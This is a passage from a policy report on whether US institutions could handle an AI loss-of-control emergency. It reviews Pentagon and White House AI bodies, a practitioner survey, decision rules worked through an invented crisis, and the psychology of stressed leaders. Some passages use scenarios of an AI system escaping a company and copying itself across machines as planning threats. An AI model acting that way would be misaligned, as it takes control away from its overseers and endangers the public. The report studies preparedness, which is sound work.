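Congress gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" in early March. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public material as of 30 June showing that the committee existed or had ever met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the lack of public material is only limited evidence that neither had happened.

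The committee should have ample seniority. The U.S. Congress made the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs its co-chairs, and gave seats to the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The committee must meet at least every three months and report by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report available to the public. It closes at the end of 2027.

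The committee is most likely to help with the test of understanding. Its duties include forecasting how AI will develop, studying how advanced AI would affect commanders' oversight of their own operations, and assessing whether people could override it. But none of its duties plainly covers an AI system that escapes from a private company with no adversary behind it. The threat analysis covers the use of advanced AI by America's adversaries, and the work on safeguards covers the Pentagon's own systems. The committee could interpret its brief to include an escape, but the political pressure has been to focus on China. A release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), presents the committee as important for competing with China. According to Axios, Banks wanted the committee to identify China's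 most influential AI figures, examine the country's security practices and study what sabotage of leading models might look like.

Judged by the other tests, the committee could do little in an emergency. Congress gave it no monitoring role, no power to give orders and no seats for other departments, companies or allies. It meets quarterly and was presumably never meant to run a crisis, so it is fairer to ask whether it will make other institutions more adequate. Basumallik and colleagues see reasons to doubt that it will. The law provides no dedicated staff or budget, and the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members might hand the work to subordinates, who could write something that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult disagreements. Basumallik and colleagues think the 11 months after the report could matter more than the report itself,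 provided that Congress keeps asking questions. Banks's letter, which also requested a staff briefing within 60 days, is encouraging in that respect.

A separate Pentagon team has the more practical job of deciding how to assess AI models. Its standard method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish applying it to its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research, which may be where the most powerful models are. The timetable is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double about six times between the law's passage in December 2025 and the January 2028 deadline.

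### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's task force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted a charter, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The members discussed no new laws or rules, but they commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. One of its subjects is "model control and accountability", which is closer to loss of control than anything in the steering committee's duties. By mid-October the force had also sternly warned AI companies about "delayed notification" of incidents.

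The force could help most with detection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the force, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. A commander facing an unexplained network failure would want to know if a company had lost track of an agent that morning. But the companies would be reporting on themselves under a voluntary accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". The system will also be limited by the companies' own monitoring, since they cannot report problems they haven't noticed.

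Understanding depends on who sets the standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the task force will let AI companies form a self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, oversaw such a body for stockbrokers when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work, but that nobody will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means and who measures it. He would bring in a national laboratory to represent the security agencies' concerns, admit outside members who could take their objections to a government overseer, and let allied bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute take part.

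Clayton's direct line to the President should help with timely decisions. But neither Stan nor ABC News describes the force as having a role in running an emergency, which would presumably stay with the National Security Council, or a power to make a company switch something off. Nguyen lists incident response among the traps the force has to avoid. He proposes that the force and the industry agree on procedures for notifying the government of major incidents, though this would still leave open who acts on the notice.

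Coordination looks more hopeful in some ways. Trump said that the force would consult operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Michael's Pentagon post also gives him a seat on the steering committee, so the two bodies would share a member. The legal basis for sharing information has been less secure. A 2015 law set up a voluntary system for companies and the government to exchange warnings about cyber threats, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reported in April that the law had expired on 30 January and that Congress was considering whether to renew it.

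Neither body has faced an AI emergency. A commander would be wise to treat both as untested, without assuming they will fail, and to find out now whom to call if an emergency begins before February.

### What 111 practitioners believe

The most direct evidence of how security professionals see their own institutions comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. 87% of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The respondents included former under secretaries and assistant secretaries, intelligence officials, diplomats, retired generals, and some academics and technical experts from outside government.

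When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination between government and companies. These correspond closely to the tests of timely decision, authority and coordination. In their written answers, respondents also doubted the government's understanding of AI. Several said it could not evaluate AI systems independently and had to take companies' word for what the systems could do. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said there was no framework for deciding what to do about a warning sign of loss of control.

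Answers to some of the specialist questions were no more reassuring. Almost none of the 42 people who answered the nuclear weapons section thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. The cybersecurity section, which also had 42 respondents, asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. That last answer is sensible, but it would not help a commander who has never seen the system.

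The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Some of this spread may come from different readings of "outside human control", which is as ambiguous as "loss of control". Most respondents do not seem to have had the worst case in mind, because only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...*, refers to the loosely worded question about human control, to which 87% answered at least 10%.

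The security professionals surveyed split evenly on whether reliable signs would precede the arrival of an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. The question did not cover loss of control, so the answers do not show whether they would expect warning of that.

The most quoted result needs careful reading. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was, and separately how much risk of one society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. They report that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, but only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Of those 56, 45% (about 25 people) chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. Another 16% chose the same range for both, so they might put the risk slightly above or slightly below their limit. The 61% is therefore about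 34 people, of whom only about 25 clearly put the risk above their limit. Many of the other respondents declined to name a limit, which is reasonable for such a hard question.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote the survey's foreword with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They begin with an idea from Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's in-house strategist for four decades, who thought misjudging one's own institution's ability to adapt was more dangerous than misjudging an enemy's strength. Shanahan and Reiner consider the respondents' judgment largely correct and are troubled that it has not led institutions to act. They may well be right, but a survey measures perceived adequacy. It can show that experienced people, who know things outsiders don't, doubt their institutions.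 Exercises or real incidents are needed to show whether those institutions would actually fail.

### The dissenters and the sample

Some respondents thought the security community was too fearful. One complained that its leaders had "focused too much on the risk", which held back innovation, and another blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control". About a quarter of the comments on what limits the military's use of AI cited slow and outdated purchasing. Other respondents doubted the technology itself. They thought that officials overestimated current AI, that companies defined AGI to attract investment, and that the term was not useful for making policy.

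The people who feared AI and the people who wanted more of it both had a low opinion of the institution, but they disagreed about what it was too slow to do. Someone who chose "speed of response" as the biggest gap might want faster containment of a runaway system or faster purchase of defensive AI, and the percentages don't show which. On the general trade-off, 38% wanted a balance between speed and safety, and only slightly more people leaned towards safety than towards speed.

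The survey has serious limits, most of which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited through their own professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias, although the foreword suggests that the sample's size was meant to keep it from leaning too far either way. Some 93% of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, almost certainly a much higher share than in the officer corps, and all were based in the United States. The options always appeared in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top, and 16 people answered in an interview, where they may have been more guarded.

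The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supports a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This does not make the answers false. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in this sort of question, and the report includes results that fit poorly with the funder's position. But the funder had an interest in which questions the survey asked.

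Nobody outside the project knows how many respondents were serving officers, which is the survey's largest problem as evidence about military decisions. DiMolfetta reported that nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department, but the survey's own figure is 47% of those with government experience, or about 45 people. That group includes both civilians and officers, some of them former staff. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's serious AI incidents, so opinions may have hardened since.

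### Evidence from other countries

There is very little comparable evidence from elsewhere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on what the national security community thought about these questions. The March 2025 Ottawa workshop included security officials, but it produced shared conclusions rather than a count of individual opinions.

Chinese officers publish doubts about their own institution. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, collected examples in a 2019 article for the website War on the Rocks. One official slogan, the "five incapables", refers to commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. The slogan was not written about AI, but it describes ways commanders could also fail in an AI emergency. The Communist Party uses such slogans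 to push officers into better training, so the slogans' popularity is weak evidence of what officers privately believe.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, comes closer to the subject. It reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, in which defence experts worried about the quality of their forces' data, the security of their networks and whether commanders could trust AI systems in combat. These are mostly doubts about using AI well, and they resemble the American respondents' concerns about data stuck in separate systems and unreliable models. American commanders have little other evidence for judging whether their Chinese counterparts would trust Beijing to contain an AI system that was out of control.

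## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

A commander who cannot tell what caused a crisis, or whether any of the governments involved can handle it, still has to recommend something. Economists, statisticians and military analysts have proposed several rules for such choices. Two officers who agree about the evidence but use different rules may recommend opposite actions.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

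An army's transport officer does not know which trucks will break down next month, but years of records show roughly how many will. The American economist Frank Knight called this "risk" in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), because people can measure the probabilities, and used "true uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. He was trying to explain why some businesses make profits. A firm that faces measurable risks can treat its losses as a regular cost, much as the transport officer orders spare parts. Nobody can plan this way for the first AI system to escape human control, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability.

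Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in between. Ellsberg was then a RAND analyst who advised the US government on nuclear war. He asked people to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. A player names a colour, picks an urn and wins $100 for drawing that colour. Most people chose the urn with the known mixture whether they bet on red or black. No probabilities can justify both choices, because if the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below 50%, the chance of drawing black must be above 50%.

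Some of these people kept to their choices even after Ellsberg had explained the problem, so they were not simply confused. One was Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory of rational choice they were violating. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for situations in which people have some information, but too little to be confident in any one set of probabilities. In these situations, many people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their own best estimate, though they don't expect it to happen. A few of his subjects preferred the unknown urn, and he thought them just as reasonable.

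Everyone in Ellsberg's experiment at least knew that the balls were red or black and what each would pay. In deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the possible outcomes or how actions lead to them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of very long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) also include disagreement about how good or bad the outcomes would be in their definition. They had problems such as climate change in mind, but an AI emergency could create deep uncertainty in an hour. Officials might disagree about whether disconnecting data centres would stop a system, and the real cause of the emergency might be one that nobody had considered.

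Even when the probabilities are unknown, a president will want an estimate. Asking more experts may not help much, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust as well as decisions. For example, an intelligence chief who changes an estimate from 60% to 30% in a few hours may have reasoned well both times, but people will take the next estimate less seriously.

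### Four rules and an invented crisis

The following example, including every number in it, is invented and simplifies the kind of crisis that Smith and colleagues put to their players. A country's networks are failing, and the cause is a hostile state, an uncontrolled AI system or a criminal gang. The commander can recommend mobilising against the state, locking down the networks jointly with that state, or only hardening the country's own systems by patching them, isolating the infected parts and restoring clean copies. The losses run from 0 to 100 and combine deaths, economic damage and the danger of war.

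| Option | Loss if a state did it | Loss if it is an uncontrolled AI | Loss if criminals did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the state | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Lock down networks jointly with the state | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Harden systems only | 50 | 55 | 40 |

Mobilising works well if a state is responsible, but if an AI system is responsible, it wastes time and threatens a country that did nothing. The joint lockdown is the best response to an AI system but a terrible one if the partner is the attacker. Hardening is never the best option, but it avoids disaster whoever is responsible.

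The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. For each option, the commander multiplies each loss by the probability of its cause and adds up the results. Suppose the intelligence chief puts the probabilities at 0.6 for a state, 0.2 for an AI system and 0.2 for criminals. Mobilising then has an expected loss of (0.6 × 20) + (0.2 × 90) + (0.2 × 70), or 44, the lowest of the three options. The cyber chief puts the probabilities at 0.4 for a state, 0.4 for an AI system and 0.2 for criminals. The joint lockdown then has the lowest expected loss, at 46. The two chiefs agree about every loss in the table, but their different probabilities lead one to recommend a step towards war with a country that the other wants as a partner.

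A commander who trusts neither chief could use a rule often called minimax, which needs no probabilities. The commander finds the largest loss that each option could bring and picks the option for which it is smallest. Here that option is hardening, with a largest possible loss of 55.

Savage proposed a variation that uses regret, meaning the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option for the same cause. If a state is responsible, the loss is 50 from hardening and 20 from mobilising, so the regret of hardening is 30. It is 35 if the cause is an AI system and 10 if it is criminals. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again hardening. An inquiry would judge the commander in roughly the same way, by comparing the decision with the best one available.

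| Option | Expected loss (intelligence chief) | Expected loss (cyber chief) | Worst-case loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the state | **44** | 58 | 90 | 70 |
| Lock down networks jointly with the state | 58 | **46** | 80 | 60 |
| Harden systems only | 49 | 50 | **55** | **35** |

Ellsberg himself proposed a compromise between trusting an estimate and preparing for the worst. Suppose the president leans towards the intelligence chief's estimate but accepts that the cyber chief may be right. The president would score each option by a weighted average of its expected loss under the intelligence chief's estimate and its highest expected loss under either chief's estimate. The more confidence the intelligence chief's estimate deserves, the more weight the first loss gets. In this example, the president should mobilise if that weight is above about 62%, and otherwise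 harden.

Lempert and his co-authors developed robust decision-making, a procedure for finding an option that performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and value judgements. Analysts use a computer to generate hundreds or even millions of scenarios. They propose an option, search for scenarios in which it does badly, revise it and search again. Lempert and his colleagues would rather include a few impossible scenarios than leave out one that turns out to matter.

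They also recommend asking how far the probabilities would have to move before the choice changed. If the chance of criminals stays at 0.2, mobilising has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of a state attack is above about 0.52. The joint lockdown is best below about 0.46, and hardening is best in between. The intelligence chief's case for mobilising therefore depends on telling a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.52 for a kind of event that nobody has seen before.

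Robust options are often adaptive, meaning they change as information arrives. Suppose hardening gave the commander enough time to identify the cause and switch to the best option, and the delay added 15 to that option's loss. The expected loss would then be 37 on either chief's probabilities, which is better than any option in the table. But attribution can take weeks, so the cause might stay unknown and leave the country with hardening alone. On the intelligence chief's probabilities, hardening first has a lower expected loss than mobilising at once only if the chance of identifying the cause in time is above about 42%.

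A commander with an hour to decide cannot generate a million scenarios. Planners would have to do most of this work before the crisis and give the commander a short list of options and the evidence that should prompt a switch between them. Lempert and his co-authors admit that robustness appeals to people who want to avoid disaster, and less to those who care most about a brief chance to overturn the existing order. A government that expected to lose everything within a year might rationally gamble.

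### Adding doubt about institutions

The table leaves out the possibility that nobody can carry out the option the commander recommends. The joint lockdown is the easiest of the three options to doubt, because it needs two rival governments and dozens of companies to act together within hours.

Suppose the lockdown succeeds with probability q, and that a failed lockdown results in a loss of 90 whatever the cause. Under the cyber chief's probabilities, a successful lockdown has an expected loss of 46. Allowing for failure, the expected loss is 46q + 90(1 − q) = 90 − 44q. If hardening is sure to work, its expected loss is 50, so the lockdown is better only when q is above 40/44, or about 0.91. A commander who was 90% confident in both governments should still reject the lockdown, even though it was the best option before the possibility of failure was considered.

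This result depends largely on the assumption that hardening cannot fail. The companies that would have to disconnect their networks are often the same ones that would have to patch them. If hardening works with probability r and, like the lockdown, leads to a loss of 90 when it fails, the lockdown is better whenever q is more than about 0.91 times r. When both probabilities are 70%, the lockdown is again better, with an expected loss of about 59 against 62 for hardening. Doubt that applies equally to every option may not change how they rank.

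Doubting civilians but not one's own forces can be dangerous, because it can lead a general to recommend a confrontation he would otherwise reject. Suppose he gives the lockdown and the hardening a 70% chance of working, because civilians run them, but doesn't consider that mobilisation could also fail. Even on the cyber chief's probabilities, mobilising now has the lowest expected loss, at 58. If the general also gave mobilisation a 70% chance of working, and a failed mobilisation also meant a loss of 90, its expected loss would rise to about 68 and it would become the worst option.

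Worst-case reasoning works poorly when leaders doubt that institutions can manage the threat. If a failed lockdown and failed hardening can each lead to a loss of 90, all three options have the same worst case, so leaders cannot use this rule to choose among them.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project had to consider a worst case in which everyone on Earth would die. At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley on how such a bomb might work, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether its heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a self-sustaining reaction that would consume the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton.

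Compton is supposed to have set a limit on acceptable risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the story to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In Buck's account, Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million, and the scientists' estimate was just below that.

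There are good reasons to doubt this. Many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe added that Compton had never seen the calculations. The number also varies between accounts, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

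Bethe's main objection was that there was never a probability to report. He had soon found that Teller's reaction was "incredibly unlikely", and in later life he called it "simply impossible". He was a little more careful when he testified to a Senate committee, saying only that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. The difference matters less for physics than for anyone hoping to use the case as a precedent, because if Bethe was right, Compton's threshold was not a measured risk that a responsible leader had chosen to accept.

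The fullest calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere is in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the report to the year after the first atomic test, so nobody could have used the finished version to approve that test, although Bethe recalled that he and his colleagues had already settled the question. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and it loses energy when its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the "safety factor". As long as it stayed above 1, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, and the reaction would die out.

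No one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed, for example, that any two nuclei that collided hard enough to touch would react. Even so, the energy losses were always greater than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains shrank as the air got hotter, but it was still about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, and a bomb heats the air to only a few million.

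The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The physicists admitted that some more complicated form of burning remained a distant possibility and recommended further work. The reasons for doing that work grew as bombs became larger. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions but did not directly tell the experimenters what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

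LA-602 used worst-case assumptions, which is different from deciding by the worst-case rule. The physicists made every doubtful number as pessimistic as they reasonably could and found that the bomb still could not ignite the air. An argument like this can settle a question without anyone knowing the probabilities. Commanders could use it for some narrow questions about AI. For example, if a system can run only on a certain kind of chip, the number of those chips limits how many copies can run at once, whatever passwords it has stolen. But the physicists knew a great deal about how hot gas loses energy, and nobody has equally reliable laws for how an AI system will behave or how quickly a cabinet will agree.

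### The case for and against planning for the worst

Minimax comes from game theory, where it makes good sense. In a game that one player can win only if the other loses, a skilled opponent will look for the move that hurts most, so a player should prepare for that move. In a 1956 article, Ellsberg thought that even there the rule was too defensive for most players. It suited a "reluctant duelist", somebody forced into a contest who wants only to lose as little as possible. A commander whose country's networks are failing may well fit that description. The rule is also quick to apply, and it is hard to fault when the precaution is cheap. For example, a hospital can justify keeping its generator full of fuel without knowing how likely a power cut is.

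The problem with the worst-case rule is that it gives the same weight to a likely disaster and a barely conceivable one. Suppose somebody in the invented crisis points out a one-in-a-million chance that the emergency patches contain a hidden flaw, which would raise the loss from hardening to 100. The rule now rejects hardening and picks the joint lockdown, whose worst case is 80. A different official could switch the choice back to hardening by thinking of an even worse outcome for the lockdown. The decision would then depend on who could imagine the worst outcome. Savage knew that the rule could produce unreasonable results of this kind and that people in a group could manipulate it.

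In that example the precaution caused the disaster. The formal rule can account for this if the table includes that outcome, but people who reason informally about worst cases often consider only the worst the threat could do and overlook the worst their response could do. The "one percent doctrine" associated with US Vice President Dick Cheney, under which officials were to treat a 1% chance of certain threats as a certainty, has the same weakness. Mobilising against a nuclear-armed state that had done nothing could start a nuclear war. A commander who treats a 1% chance of an uncontrolled AI system as a certainty would seem to have just as much reason to treat a 1% chance of that war the same way.

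The wartime physicists faced a version of this problem. Stopping work on the bomb would have removed any danger of igniting the air, but they feared that German scientists would finish one first. Planning only for the worst case would have led them to stop or carry on, depending on whether they considered their own bomb or a German one.

Including every catastrophe makes the table more accurate, but it can leave the rule unable to pick an option. Mobilising could lead to nuclear war. A joint lockdown could give a hostile state control of the networks that the country needs to defend itself, and hardening alone could let an AI system spread until nobody can remove it. If all three count as the loss of the country, the worst cases are equal and the rule gives no answer. The commander would then have to judge which disaster was more likely, which the rule was meant to avoid. A rough judgement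 might be enough, because a commander can sometimes tell that one disaster is much more likely than another without putting a number on either.

Defenders of worst-case reasoning can reply that permanent losses deserve extra weight. A country can rebuild a power grid, and its institutions may learn from the failure, but neither is possible after extinction. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Expected deaths alone would not support him. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was causing in an average day. Compton's hesitation is justified only if one counts something beyond the people then living, such as everyone who might come after them.

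This reply is persuasive, but it changes the rule. Giving permanent losses extra weight means putting larger numbers in the table, and the commander still has to consider how likely those losses are. The extra weight is also a reason to prefer steps that leave other choices open. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States as a whole put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options as possible.

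In the invented crisis, this favours disconnecting a data centre over firing a missile, since engineers can reconnect the data centre the next morning. But waiting can also be irreversible. If an AI system is copying itself to new machines every few minutes, a commander who waits to keep options open may lose some of them.

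## How doubt about institutions affects judgement

Every decision rule starts from someone's judgement of what might happen and how bad it would be. In a crisis, commanders have to make that judgement under pressure, and doubting the government may affect how well they do it. Leaders who expect the crisis committee to fail might search harder for other options, give up searching, take control themselves, or decide that the warning must be wrong. Psychological theories predict each of these reactions, but psychologists have tested the theories mostly on students and other members of the public, so they may not apply to senior officers.

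### Hope and time

In *Decision Making* (1977), the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann set out a theory of how people make stressful choices. They thought that people in danger consider, often without noticing, whether it would be risky to carry on as before and whether it would be risky to switch to the most obvious alternative. If both look risky, people consider whether they can hope to find something better and whether they have time to look for it.

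When people have hope of finding a better option and time to look for it, they search carefully, which Janis and Mann called "vigilance". When they lose that hope, they fall into "defensive avoidance" and put off the decision, leave it to someone else, or exaggerate the merits of the least bad option until its faults stop bothering them. When they still have hope but are running out of time, they enter "hypervigilance", a state close to panic in which they jump between options and take the first that seems to offer relief.

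Doubt about institutions would affect judgement mainly by reducing hope. Suppose a commander thinks that a joint lockdown is the best answer to a network failure, but believes that the two governments could never arrange one. If every other option looks terrible, the theory predicts that the commander will avoid the decision. This could look responsible, because the commander might ask for another assessment or point out, correctly, that the decision belongs to civilians. Doubt could have a different effect on a commander whose own forces offer a promising option, because that commander could still hope to solve the problem without the government. With an hour to decide, the commander might seize on the option without checking it.

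The evidence for this theory is mixed. In 1987 the Israeli psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks, but never gave any. The threatened students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, much as Janis and Mann would predict for people close to panic. But they did so whether or not they thought they could control the shocks, which is a slight problem for the theory because it gives hope a large role.

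With Gregory Herek and Paul Huth, Janis also studied real leaders. They scored historical accounts of 19 international crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War for decision-making faults, such as ignoring alternatives. Crises with more of these faults tended to end worse for the United States. This is one of the few results about people at the top of a government. However, historians who know that a crisis ended badly may be more inclined to describe the decisions as careless. The scores also didn't measure hope, so they cannot show that losing hope made leaders careless.

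### Threat, information and control

A leader under threat may also listen to fewer people. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that threats affect individuals, groups and organisations in much the same way. People take in less information from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people higher up the hierarchy. Both changes push them towards the response they know best. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting staff, define a threat as an outside event from which people "perceive impending negative or harmful consequences for their vital interests". Because the definition depends on perception, a false alarm should make people just as rigid as a real attack.

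Rigidity is often useful. A fire crew at an ordinary house fire should do what it has practised, and somebody should be in charge. Rigidity becomes dangerous when the practised response does not fit. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a conference paper about emergencies, warns that it can be harmful in a crisis that is new or very large.

If the theory applies to an AI emergency, commanders will tend to treat a network failure as an attack by a hostile state, since that is what they have trained for. The people who could correct them might be engineers at an AI company, who are unlikely to be consulted once leaders rely on a smaller group. Doubt could make this worse, because leaders who distrust the wider government have an extra reason to consult fewer people. They would then hear less from those who could show them that their distrust was misplaced. This effect of doubt is an extrapolation,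 because Staw and colleagues wrote about threats in general.

Their paper reviewed earlier research, much of it on stress in individuals. More than four decades later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still list basic questions for researchers to settle, including which kinds of threat make people rigid and under what conditions. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found contrary evidence in a 1991 experiment in which US Navy personnel made decisions with a partner, some of them under stress. Those under stress paid more attention to their partner's opinion, whether they were the higher- or lower-ranking partner. Pairs of sailors in a laboratory differ from a cabinet, but the result makes it harder to assume that stress always leads senior people to stop listening.

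Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts that people take more risks, rather than becoming rigid, when every option looks like a loss. In their most famous example, a disease threatens 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and gambling on saving everyone, 72% of respondents took the certain option. When the same options were described by the number of deaths, 78% gambled. A commander who sees only losses ahead might likewise prefer a strike that could end the crisis to a containment plan with certain losses. The two predictions don't always conflict, because a response can be both familiar and a gamble, like the air strikes that LeMay wanted in 1962.

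Organisations can guard against rigidity in advance. *Reexamining threat rigidity* recommends the methods of high-reliability organisations such as aircraft carriers. It also recommends crew resource management, training that airlines adopted to get junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. To prepare for an AI threat, a commander might decide now which engineers to call and give them permission to interrupt.

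### A threat without a remedy

Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, published a model in 1992 to explain why people act on some frightening messages and avoid others. In the model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they ask whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. They try to deal with the danger if they think they can, and otherwise deal with their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing whoever told them about it.

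A briefing on AI could easily backfire. If officials tell a president that an AI system might destroy the country and that no agency could stop it, Witte's model predicts that the president may decide the officials are exaggerating. Doubt about institutions would then make the president complacent.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the best summary of the evidence, gives only limited support to this idea. It combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal, a message that stresses danger to persuade, with a comparison group. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw a fear appeal scored above the comparison group's average.

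Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they told people that the remedy would work or that they could carry it out, which fits Witte's model. But messages without this reassurance were only weaker, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also tested an older idea, which Janis helped develop, that very frightening messages drive people into defensive avoidance, but high levels of fear did no worse than moderate ones. Some earlier reviews were less favourable, including one from 2013 that found negative effects, but Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data.

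It would therefore be unwise to keep bad news from leaders on the grounds that they will stop listening. However, the studies do not quite test how a leader who doubts the institution would react, because leaving out reassurance is different from convincing people that nothing works. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet with no advice still knows that people can quit, while the doubting commander already believes that the government can't contain the system. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people felt, so the results are better evidence about the effects of messages than about the effects of fear itself.

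Fear appeals were also more effective when they asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they asked for a habit, such as regular exercise. So an aide who wants a doubtful general to prepare might have more success bringing one order to sign than asking for constant vigilance. But fear appeals had a larger effect on audiences with more women, and most senior officers are men, so even the average figure may overstate their effect in a military briefing.

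### Feeling ignorant and trusting the government

A crisis might also make a leader's doubt disappear. System justification theory holds that people are motivated to defend the institutions they live under, partly because it is uncomfortable to criticise something they depend on. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, Shepherd and Kay (2012) used this theory to predict that people who don't understand an important issue will feel dependent on the government, come to trust it more, and then avoid information that might undermine that trust. They tested this prediction in five studies.

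| Study | Participants | What the study compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
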